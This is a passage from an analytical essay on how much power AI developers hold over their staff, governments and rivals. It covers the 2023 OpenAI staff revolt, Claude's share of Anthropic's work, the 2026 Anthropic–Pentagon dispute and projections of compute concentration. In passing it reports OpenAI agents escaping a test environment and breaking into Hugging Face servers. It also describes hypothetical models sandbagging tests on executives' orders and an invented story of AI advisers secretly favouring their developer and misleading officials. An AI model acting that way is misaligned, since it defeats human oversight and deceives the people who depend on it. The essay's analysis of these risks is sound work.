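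Investors pressed for Altman's return, but the negotiations failed. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and one of the four directors, told staff on Sunday night that Altman would definitely not return. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then said it was hiring Altman and Brockman.

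On Monday, employees sent the board an open letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the three directors still holding out reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever had by then changed sides and apologised. About 500 employees signed at first, and more than 700 had signed by the afternoon. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). AP (2023) obtained a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

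More than 500 OpenAI employees signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and telling them, "you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI" (InformationWeek, *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*). They also alleged that the board had said that the destruction of the company would be consistent with its mission. Microsoft announced that it was offering jobs to all OpenAI employees. On Wednesday Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

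### Why the threat worked

The board could not have replaced in time the 747 employees who had signed. Few people outside OpenAI had trained a model as capable as OpenAI's, and most of them worked for its rivals. The 23 employees who had not signed could hardly have kept the company going.

Signing was also fairly safe. Nobody had to resign unless the board refused, and each new signature made it harder for the board to punish those who signed. Microsoft's offer removed much of the remaining risk. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power, so employees could expect to continue their work on similar machines. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employee shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

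Microsoft's role came up again in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had worried about employees leaving en masse. He had wanted to hire Altman and Brockman and keep them from joining Google or Musk's company xAI, or founding a new company, as Courthouse News reports. Musk's lawyer called Microsoft instrumental in the reinstatement. Nadella denied demanding it and said Microsoft had wanted to stabilise OpenAI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

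Nadella acknowledged discussing 14 possible members for a new board. His group vetoed at least two of them, though he described its input as suggestions, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. It is therefore hard to tell how much the employees achieved by themselves. Microsoft's job offer would have put little pressure on the board if nobody had wanted to accept it, but the employees' threat to leave would have been weaker if they had no other jobs to go to.

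### Staff power used against the overseers

The directors had dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him. At the trial, board members and executives described him as dishonest with senior colleagues and resistant to the board's oversight. Altman said he had not been trying to deceive the board. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever testified he had thought about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal.

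The employees either corrected a bad decision or, if the directors were right, reinstated a chief executive who was avoiding oversight. The directors lost in either case because they could not run OpenAI without its staff. A company's dependence on its staff limits anyone the staff oppose, which in 2023 was the board meant to oversee the company.

Some of those who helped Altman had doubts about him. Murati later testified that Altman had told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Yet on that Monday she and colleagues posted that "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, said he did not want OpenAI to be destroyed. Employees may support a leader they distrust if they think the company will collapse without him.

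Something similar could happen at Anthropic, whose Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep the company to its public mission. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the company's stock-market filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. An oversight body may be unable to act against a popular founder unless the staff support it or are at least divided.

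### How Anthropic measured Claude's share of the work

By November 2023, OpenAI's employees had written almost all of the company's code themselves. In September 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, according to Anthropic's revised stock-market filing, as reported in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

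Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company calculated an earlier figure of more than 80% in May 2026. The company counted the lines of code merged into production, the software it runs, and worked out which of them Claude had written. The September figure is presumably a similar count. The method misses some of Claude's work, and the remaining lines include code generated by other software, so people probably wrote much less than a tenth of the code. If engineers had typed the last tenth themselves, each could have been writing up to 4.5 times as much by hand as in 2024, which is hard to believe.

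Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate covers more than code, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Claude "leads" a task when it can complete most of it from a general instruction, under human supervision (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*). About 90% of the work was done in "collaboration", in which Claude does large parts under close human direction. The 90% probably includes the work that Claude leads, since the two figures add up to more than 100%.

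Neither figure measures what Anthropic could do if its engineers left. Suppose an engineer spends half her time writing code and the other half choosing what to build and checking the results. If Claude wrote all the code instantly, she would get twice as much done. If she then resigned and nobody else could do the choosing and checking, the work would stop, even though Claude had been writing 100% of the code.

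Estimates of the real gain in output are far below 45-fold. A writer for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed in October 2025 that engineers would become less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, started from an eightfold rise in code per person at Anthropic and concluded that coding agents had made researchers more than twice as productive. He assumed that each new line was worth as much as an old one, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median answer was a fourfold gain, which the company thought somewhat too high.

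METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic from the inside. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the pace estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

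### The work that still needs people

In one experiment, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers was closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

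Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour and showed the model only the work up to that point. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged the suggestions. Claude Mythos Preview, the best model at the time, beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Claude could therefore correct many mistakes, but good researchers still had much better judgement.

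People also have to check what the agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. If Anthropic let more of this work through unread, it would need fewer people but understand less of its own software. Junior jobs make up a smaller share of its technical hiring than before, so experienced staff may come to hold more of the power to refuse.

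### What a mass resignation could stop today

AI gives a company more to fall back on when most of its staff leave. Suppose OpenAI in 2023 could have survived on half of its normal output, and that its 770 employees were interchangeable. (Both assumptions are simplifications.) If AI multiplied what each person could do, fewer people could produce that half, so more would have to resign to stop the company:

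| Output per person, compared with 2023 | People needed for half the 2023 output | Resignations that would stop the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 385 | 386 |
| 2 times | 193 | 578 |
| 4 times | 97 | 674 |
| 17 times | 23 | 748 |

If productivity had risen two- to fourfold, as estimated for Anthropic, the 747 people who signed the letter would still have been more than enough. If it had risen 17-fold, they would have been one person short. Using the 45-fold rise in code as a measure of productivity would wrongly suggest that the 23 people who had not signed could have carried on without the others.

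Employees are not interchangeable in practice, and a few specialists who know how to restart a failed training run might halt training by leaving. A company that survived on half of its old output would also struggle to keep up with rivals. If the 747 employees had joined Microsoft and used equally good AI there, they would still have outnumbered the remaining staff by more than 30 to one.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

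A handful of employees has much less power than 747 employees. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI first accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", in a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). On 9 October the company publicly called their conduct a breach of trust. It maintained that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe the conduct in detail.

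The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company had told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job.

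Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep it possible to monitor AI systems. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from the material he shared. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Without knowing what they shared, outsiders can't tell which account is right.

The three employees had not refused to work or threatened to leave, so the case is an imperfect test of refusal. It does show that a developer may depend very little on any three employees. OpenAI removed them and kept operating, and ABC News mentions no colleagues threatening to leave too.

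A few people can still make it harder for a company to keep a danger secret, because they can tell an outside evaluator without mass support. METR had published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, before the dismissals became public. But the three who were dismissed feared that OpenAI's statements about their departure would discourage others from disagreeing openly. If so, outsiders would learn less from OpenAI's researchers, even though they stayed at the company.

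### Fewer rivals, fewer places to go

OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave in 2023 partly because several other companies wanted to hire them. An employee's leverage depends on how her present job compares with her best alternative. Suppose an engineer earns $1 million a year and would have to leave if she refused an order she thinks is wrong. If a rival would pay her $950,000 for similar work, refusing costs her $50,000 a year. If one developer holds most of the world's AI capability and the best job elsewhere pays $300,000, refusing costs her $700,000 a year. She is then much less able to refuse, even though AI has not taken over any of her work.

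Concentration also makes it harder for employees to act together. Microsoft could credibly offer jobs to 770 people at once because it had the money and the compute. If no other company could do that, each employee would have to worry about being among those left without a job.

However, if nearly all the experts already work for the leading developer, it can't easily hire replacements, so a united staff might still be able to stop it. Concentration therefore does more to discourage the first people who refuse than to weaken a staff that has already united.

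Whether a developer's employees have somewhere else to go depends on compute share as well as capability share. In 2023 Microsoft had plenty of compute but relied on OpenAI for its leading models, so it was able and eager to hire OpenAI's staff. Meta was in a similar position two years later, with plenty of chips but behind in capability. Even when a developer is far ahead in capability, its employees can go elsewhere if other companies have enough chips and want to catch up.

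The employees would be in a weaker position if the leader also controlled most of the chips, or if the other chip owners agreed not to hire them. Since five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, an agreement among very few firms could eliminate most of the employees' alternatives.

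## Anthropic and the US Department of War in 2026

A company can refuse its government's demands, just as employees can refuse their company's. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its Claude models for everything the law allows. The department tried to bar its contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and within eight months it had replaced Claude with other companies' models.

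### The contract and the two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told the podcast EconTalk (2026) that the Biden administration accepted restrictions on classified use that summer. The Trump administration kept them when it expanded the contract to as much as $200 million over two years in July 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that by January 2026 the terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon finds and kills a target without human involvement.

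In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop them. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of military work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, because compelling the supply of Claude implied that it was too important to do without, not too dangerous to use.

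Amodei publicly refused on Anthropic's behalf on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the department and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal designation of 3 March was narrower. Ball explains that contractors could not use Claude in their work for the department but could still use it elsewhere.

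### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. One law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and Anthropic challenged its use in a federal district court in California. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under it.

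In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled them illegal on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, without first giving the company a chance to respond. She also doubted that officials really feared sabotage. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, had called it a hostile company in a memo of 2 March, but two days later he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

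The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation, and on 25 September it upheld it 2–1. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deception and subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

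On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026). By late November the court had not decided. Morse expected it to agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Until it does, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, but Lin's judgment prevents it from enforcing the wider boycott.

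### The government's case and the company's case

The department did not want a supplier to have a say in its operations. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Anthropic described this as a misunderstanding and told the department it did not object to the use. Hegseth also argued that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", should decide what the armed forces do.

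Dwarkesh Patel strongly opposed the punishment but thought that, as defence secretary, he might have turned down the contract. He imagined Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the military's satellite internet if Musk decided that Congress had not authorised a war. No army could safely depend on a service with that condition, even though the condition sounds reasonable.

Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human oversight, and that the law had not kept up with what AI makes possible in surveillance. Ball gives the example of weather apps that sell their users' locations. Agencies can buy such data, which national security law often does not count as surveillance, and AI can now analyse all of it. (Ball and Patel are not neutral observers, since both signed a brief supporting Anthropic.)

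Both sides accepted that the department could change supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so. They disagreed about whether Anthropic could interfere in the meantime. Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, and it can't alter a model or switch it off once the department has installed it, so its restrictions were only written terms. The government eventually stopped arguing that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation and argued instead that the company could tamper with the next version. The D.C. Circuit found this fear reasonable because the department needs new versions to keep up.

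### How much each side depended on the other

According to Ball, Claude was the only large language model available on the department's classified systems when the dispute began. Anthropic's capability share in that small market was effectively 100%, but its refusal stopped nothing immediately because the installed copies kept working. The department needed those copies to stay useful only until it had replaced them.

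Removing Claude took just over seven months. The department had planned to finish by the end of August but missed that date because so many systems contained Claude, according to iNews24's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026). On 10 September Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). By early October the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

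Michael said that soldiers liked the newer OpenAI models better and found xAI's much faster. Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that the technology chief of Palantir, whose intelligence system Maven had used Claude, said the change had no operational impact. Both men had reason to play down any loss, but neither the department nor Palantir seems to have needed Claude badly enough to give in.

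Anthropic depended little on the contract, which was worth at most $100 million a year on average. But the company told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, or at least 20 times as much. Most of that loss would have come from other companies that wanted to keep the government as a customer. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the measures. One partner replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

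The government also kept seeking capabilities that only Anthropic could offer. In April 2026 the company announced Mythos, a new model it was providing for defensive cybersecurity. Journalists soon reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Department of War, was deploying it while government lawyers were defending the designation in court. A developer may therefore keep some leverage over a state that has blacklisted it, as long as its rivals can't match its best model.

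### What a state can do to a developer

A large capability share gives a developer little protection from its home government, which has many ways to put pressure on it:

| Means | How it works | Role in the 2026 dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | The state stops buying from the developer | The department replaced Claude |
| Exclusion from the supply chain | Contractors must keep the developer's products out of their government work | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |
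| Cloud and chip partners | The state tells them to choose between its business and the developer's | Hegseth's wider boycott would have had this effect; Lin ruled it illegal |
| Compulsion | The state orders the developer to supply it | Hegseth threatened it |
| Informal pressure | Officials urge customers to leave | Anthropic alleges that they did |
| Permits | The state delays the power stations that data centres need | Patel mentions the possibility |
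| Antitrust law | The state investigates or sues the developer | Patel mentions the possibility |

The government could hurt Anthropic fastest and most by pressuring its cloud and chip partners. Anthropic rents much of its compute from companies that also sell to the Pentagon, and they could cut it off within hours. Antitrust cases are much slower, and Google's have taken years, but an investigation can frighten investors long before a judge rules.

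Patel doubts that pressure through contractors will keep working. Once AI is part of everything a technology company does, he expects most such companies to give up their military contracts rather than their AI supplier. That depends on whether they can get an equally good model elsewhere. Suppose a cloud company earns 2% of its revenue from the military. If switching from Claude to a rival's model would cost 0.5% of revenue, it would drop Claude. If no rival came close and losing Claude would cost 10%, it would give up its military contracts instead. The state therefore has the least leverage over a developer when no rival's model is as good.

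### One, three or ten capable suppliers

Patel argues that the government could get around a company's refusal more easily if many suppliers had capable models, because it could turn to another company or, for camera surveillance, to an open-weight model. He is replying to people who blame the dispute on there being only three leading AI companies, which they say gives the government an easy target.

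A simple calculation shows how quickly one company's refusal loses its effect. Suppose a state wants to use AI for something objectionable, several suppliers have models good enough for it, and each decides independently whether to refuse. The state has to give up only if all of them refuse. If each refuses with probability p, the chance that all n refuse is pⁿ:

| Capable suppliers | Capability share of each, if equal | What the state has left after one refusal | Chance that all refuse, if p = 50% | Chance that all refuse, if p = 90% |
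|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Nothing, once installed models are out of date | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | 33% | Two suppliers | 12.5% | 73% |
| 10 | 10% | Nine suppliers | 0.1% | 35% |

Even if each of ten suppliers is very likely to refuse the state, the chance that all of them refuse and so stop it is only about one in three. An open-weight model counts as a supplier that cannot refuse, so one that is good enough for the task reduces that chance to zero.

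A single supplier could protect people from their government, but it would also have great power itself. If it could veto mass surveillance, it could also veto a war that most voters support, or demand political favours in return for its models. The state would have a strong reason to take it over. Patel accepts that no government would let the only company able to build nuclear weapons decide how to use them. He thinks the argument for coercing Anthropic was weak because half a dozen competitors could have supplied the department.

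Spreading capability among more companies lowers each company's share and makes the state more independent of any one of them. This should reassure people who mainly fear powerful companies, but it also weakens companies' ability to restrain a government. The dispute has encouraged this spread. Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that by April generals were calling small defence AI companies. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that getting several was now his "number one idea".

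### Joint refusal and time lost in switching

Suppliers don't really decide independently. If they shared the same objections, ten suppliers might refuse almost as readily as one. The docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March 2026. But OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon almost as soon as Anthropic's collapsed, and Google and xAI also expanded their work for the department. Employees could change their companies' decisions if enough of them threatened to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

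Fear of punishment can make the remaining suppliers less likely to refuse. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology industry association CCIA likewise sees more uncertainty for all contractors. Suppose the first of three suppliers refuses and the state punishes it. If this cuts each remaining supplier's chance of refusing from 50% to 20%, the chance that both also refuse falls from 25% to 4%. The suppliers could agree in advance to refuse together, but an agreement among competitors not to serve a customer might break antitrust law.

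A refusal that fails to stop a state can still delay it. Bangladesh's government fell within weeks of its first attacks on protesters, so in a crisis even a month without a working model could matter. Anthropic's refusal did not leave the department without a model, because it kept using the installed copies while it switched. A developer that ran the models on machines it controlled could withdraw them at once, so a state has good reason to insist on its own copies. The next refusal will probably delay the department less, since it now has models from several suppliers.

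### Laws and models that refuse

A law against a particular use applies to every supplier and to any open model the government runs itself, so its effect doesn't weaken as capability spreads. That may be why Patel wants laws on how the government can use AI even though he distrusts most AI regulation. But Ball points out that under an "all lawful uses" contract, the administration decides what is lawful until somebody stops it. After 2001, the National Security Agency took a law that let it collect records "relevant" to an investigation and interpreted it as permission to collect nearly every American phone record. It did so for years with the approval of a secret court. A legal ban works only if people outside the agency find out what it is doing and judges are willing to stop it.

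A model might also refuse on its own. Ball says that OpenAI's agreement relies on technical safeguards where Anthropic wanted contractual ones. OpenAI's model could judge during use whether a request amounted to domestic mass surveillance, and decline. It would then be one of the "many hands" that *Claude's Constitution* describes. Models have already refused government requests by accident. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

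Deliberate refusal is harder, because surveillance consists of many requests that each look harmless. A request to describe one street scene looks the same to a model whether the image is a single photograph or one of ten million frames a second. The department also tests models before it installs them, so it could notice one that refuses too much and choose another. The D.C. Circuit held that good intentions are no defence under the 2018 law, so the government might treat training a model to refuse as a reason to exclude its developer. Refusal by a model or a company can stop a state only if no other model is good enough for the job.

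## One developer far ahead: how a lead and independence can produce each other

In 2026 the US Department of War could exclude Anthropic because other companies had models good enough to replace Claude. A developer with no close rival would be much harder to replace, and if its AI could do most human work, it would also need fewer people of its own. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* includes an invented story about such a company, Apex AI. (80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want to work on large global problems.)

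### The invented case of Apex AI

In 2029 Apex, an American company, builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Its models then improve very quickly, but competitors, some of them Chinese, begin the same process within months. The US government fears that China will overtake it and puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

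By 2032 the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers, and AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block Apex's merger with a rival, Paradox AI. The merged company would have 60% of the compute behind American AI systems. The council's economic models predict collapse if the merger is blocked, and the proposal fails. The council's AI all runs on Apex's technology and quietly favours Apex. By 2035 executives of Apex and Paradox could seize the council, but they don't need to, because their AI already drafts most proposals and filters the news.

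In the story, Apex's research lead is only a few months long, but it becomes lasting because the government merges the competitors into one project and lets Apex equip it. Apex never becomes independent of people. Officials, soldiers and power-station staff could still stop it, but they go along because their AI advisers have persuaded them that all is well. That makes their cooperation more reliable, though Apex could lose it quickly if the people being advised found out what the advisers were doing.

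### Whether automated research widens a lead

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast as total human cognitive work. Once AI can replace researchers, a developer could multiply its research workforce within months, and the better models that result would do still better research.

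A follower would go through the same process. If it reaches it three months later and then improves at the same pace, it stays three months behind, but that delay would leave a much larger capability gap than it does now. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a three-month delay is a gap of 3.5 points. If automation made progress ten times faster, the same delay would be a gap of 35 points, about the difference between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. For a while, the leader's rivals would have the equivalent of a three-year-old model. The gap would shrink again once the leader ran short of improvements.

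For the delay itself to grow, the leader would probably have to hold its rivals back. Forethought suggests that the leader could buy up chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors or even sabotage their projects.

The evidence so far covers only partial automation. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has been doubling roughly every month. The two leading developers are therefore automating at the same time, which limits how far either can pull ahead.

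Leads have also become shorter. GPT-4 held the top ECI score for about a year, according to Epoch AI, whereas the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. So nobody has yet observed a runaway lead, but this doesn't refute the argument for one, which concerns AI that can do research without people.

### Exclusive access between projects and within them

Forethought expects access to the strongest AI to become concentrated, with fewer projects at the frontier and fewer people inside each project able to use its best systems.

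Rising training costs may lead projects to drop out. A frontier model is expensive to develop but cheap to offer to each additional customer, which favours a single large supplier. The first developer to automate research would also benefit from faster progress. A government might also merge its country's projects to pool their compute, or to keep their models away from rival states and terrorists. Forethought thinks such a merger could produce a lead of many years.

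Many employees of AI developers now use models with few safeguards, months before the public gets a more restricted version. Forethought expects developers to keep the most dangerous abilities, such as weapons design and advanced hacking, from the public and from many of their own staff. A chief executive could still demand full access on grounds of productivity, and a head of state on grounds of national security. Researchers need access to strong models today because they build the next ones. If AI did that work, a few executives could be the only people with access. These executives could also tell a model to do badly on tests to hide its abilities from outsiders.

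The prediction about the number of projects looks doubtful so far. In April 2025 Forethought noted that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counts six developers with a model above 50 on its index of general ability in mid-July 2026, up from two in early June. The leader's margin is better evidence, because more developers will pass any fixed score as models improve. That margin fell from four points to one in the same weeks.

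Examples of restricted access are easier to find. Anthropic offered its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity instead of releasing it to everyone. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in mid-June 2026 that Claude Fable 5, the model with the highest score on the index, was unavailable, and that the best model customers could get scored four points lower. Neither case shows that a few executives had a model to themselves, and Forethought's concern about access within projects remains a forecast.

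### A workforce that needs no persuading

Large undertakings have needed many people, any of whom could leave, complain or tell a journalist. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of AI workers, if each used as much computation as a human brain. Each AI worker could work about five times as many hours a year as a human employee.

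The developer would decide whom these workers obey, much as a ruler could have robot soldiers trained to obey only him. In one of Forethought's hypothetical examples, a company builds AI to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical orders, but managers argue that this would reduce productivity, so it refuses only illegal ones. The AI will carry out orders that the engineers might have resisted, including lawful steps that make a later coup easier.

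A developer can replace its own staff and stop hiring contractors for desk work without asking anyone, but it can replace officials only if the government agrees. Forethought's example is a popular president who fills the executive branch with AI that puts presidential orders first, while officials resign in protest and the courts let the plan go ahead. Here the president becomes independent of the civil service, and the developer gains only if the AI secretly serves the developer or the government can't do without it.

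AI is still some way from replacing even ordinary office staff. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. None of the models met Epoch AI's standard for employees, according to *Our latest work*. Two of the six had the highest ECI scores of any model, so a developer may hold a large capability share well before AI can replace its whole staff.

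### From independence to a larger share

Independence might also help an actor to increase its share. A company that employs few people has a small payroll, and if nobody can remove its leader, it need not pay dividends or explain its spending. Suppose two developers start with equal income and every dollar they put into compute adds 50 cents to their yearly income. One puts half of its income into compute and grows by 25% a year. The other puts in 90% and grows by 45% a year. After ten years the second has about 82% of the pair's combined income. (The numbers are invented, and in reality the return would fall as compute became less scarce.)

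80,000 Hours describes an extreme version, in which one company or country outgrows the rest of the world. If an actor with 1% of the world's output grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would produce half of the world's output after 20 years and 99% after 40. 80,000 Hours regards this as speculative, because the actor would have to keep its monopoly on the best AI throughout.

An independent actor may also find it easier to keep a lead secret. People who leave a developer take what they know to its rivals, and people who stay may warn outsiders. AI workers under one person's control would do neither unless their instructions allowed it.

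None of these effects has yet raised a developer's share. The leading developers' growth has depended on more cooperation. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue buys compute and compute produces better AI. Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue rose from an annual rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Customers chose to pay that money, and investors and lenders added more. A developer that alarmed them by escaping all oversight could end up spending less on compute, even if compute took a larger part of its income.

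The oil states show that independence does not always lead to growth. Bahrain's rulers needed little from most of their citizens and could spend oil revenue freely, but they had no way to make it grow. An independent actor gains share only if it also controls something that grows, as AI might.

### Two developers with most of the world's compute

In May 2026 Epoch AI worked out how quickly the leading developers could come to use most of the world's compute. Suppose that Anthropic and OpenAI together use 20% of it, that their compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, and that the world total triples each year. Their share is then multiplied by 4/3 every year:

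share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

This gives 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. Epoch AI called the projection naive. Small changes in the growth rates alter it a great deal:

| Yearly growth of the two developers' compute | Yearly growth of the world total | Share after 2.5 years | Share after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 41% | 84% |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 20% | 20% |
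| 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 32% | 50% |
| 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 65% | Impossible (100% after 3.4 years) |

The world total may now be growing more slowly than threefold a year, since sales of new computing power have been growing only about 2.5-fold a year and Epoch AI sees weak signs of a further slowdown. The two developers' growth is uncertain too. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Better chips would make their compute grow faster than their spending, while the higher rental prices of 2026 would make it grow more slowly.

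The last row of the table shows why the trend can't continue for long. While the two developers have a small share, they can grow by renting machines that others would have used. Once they use most of the world's compute, they can grow only as fast as the industry builds more. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require spending on chips and data centres to more than double each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed $16 trillion in 2031, or about 15% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

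Money and parts are already short. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending at five large American technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that AI chip production in 2025 was limited by memory and by advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into a finished chip.

### What a share of 80% would still depend on

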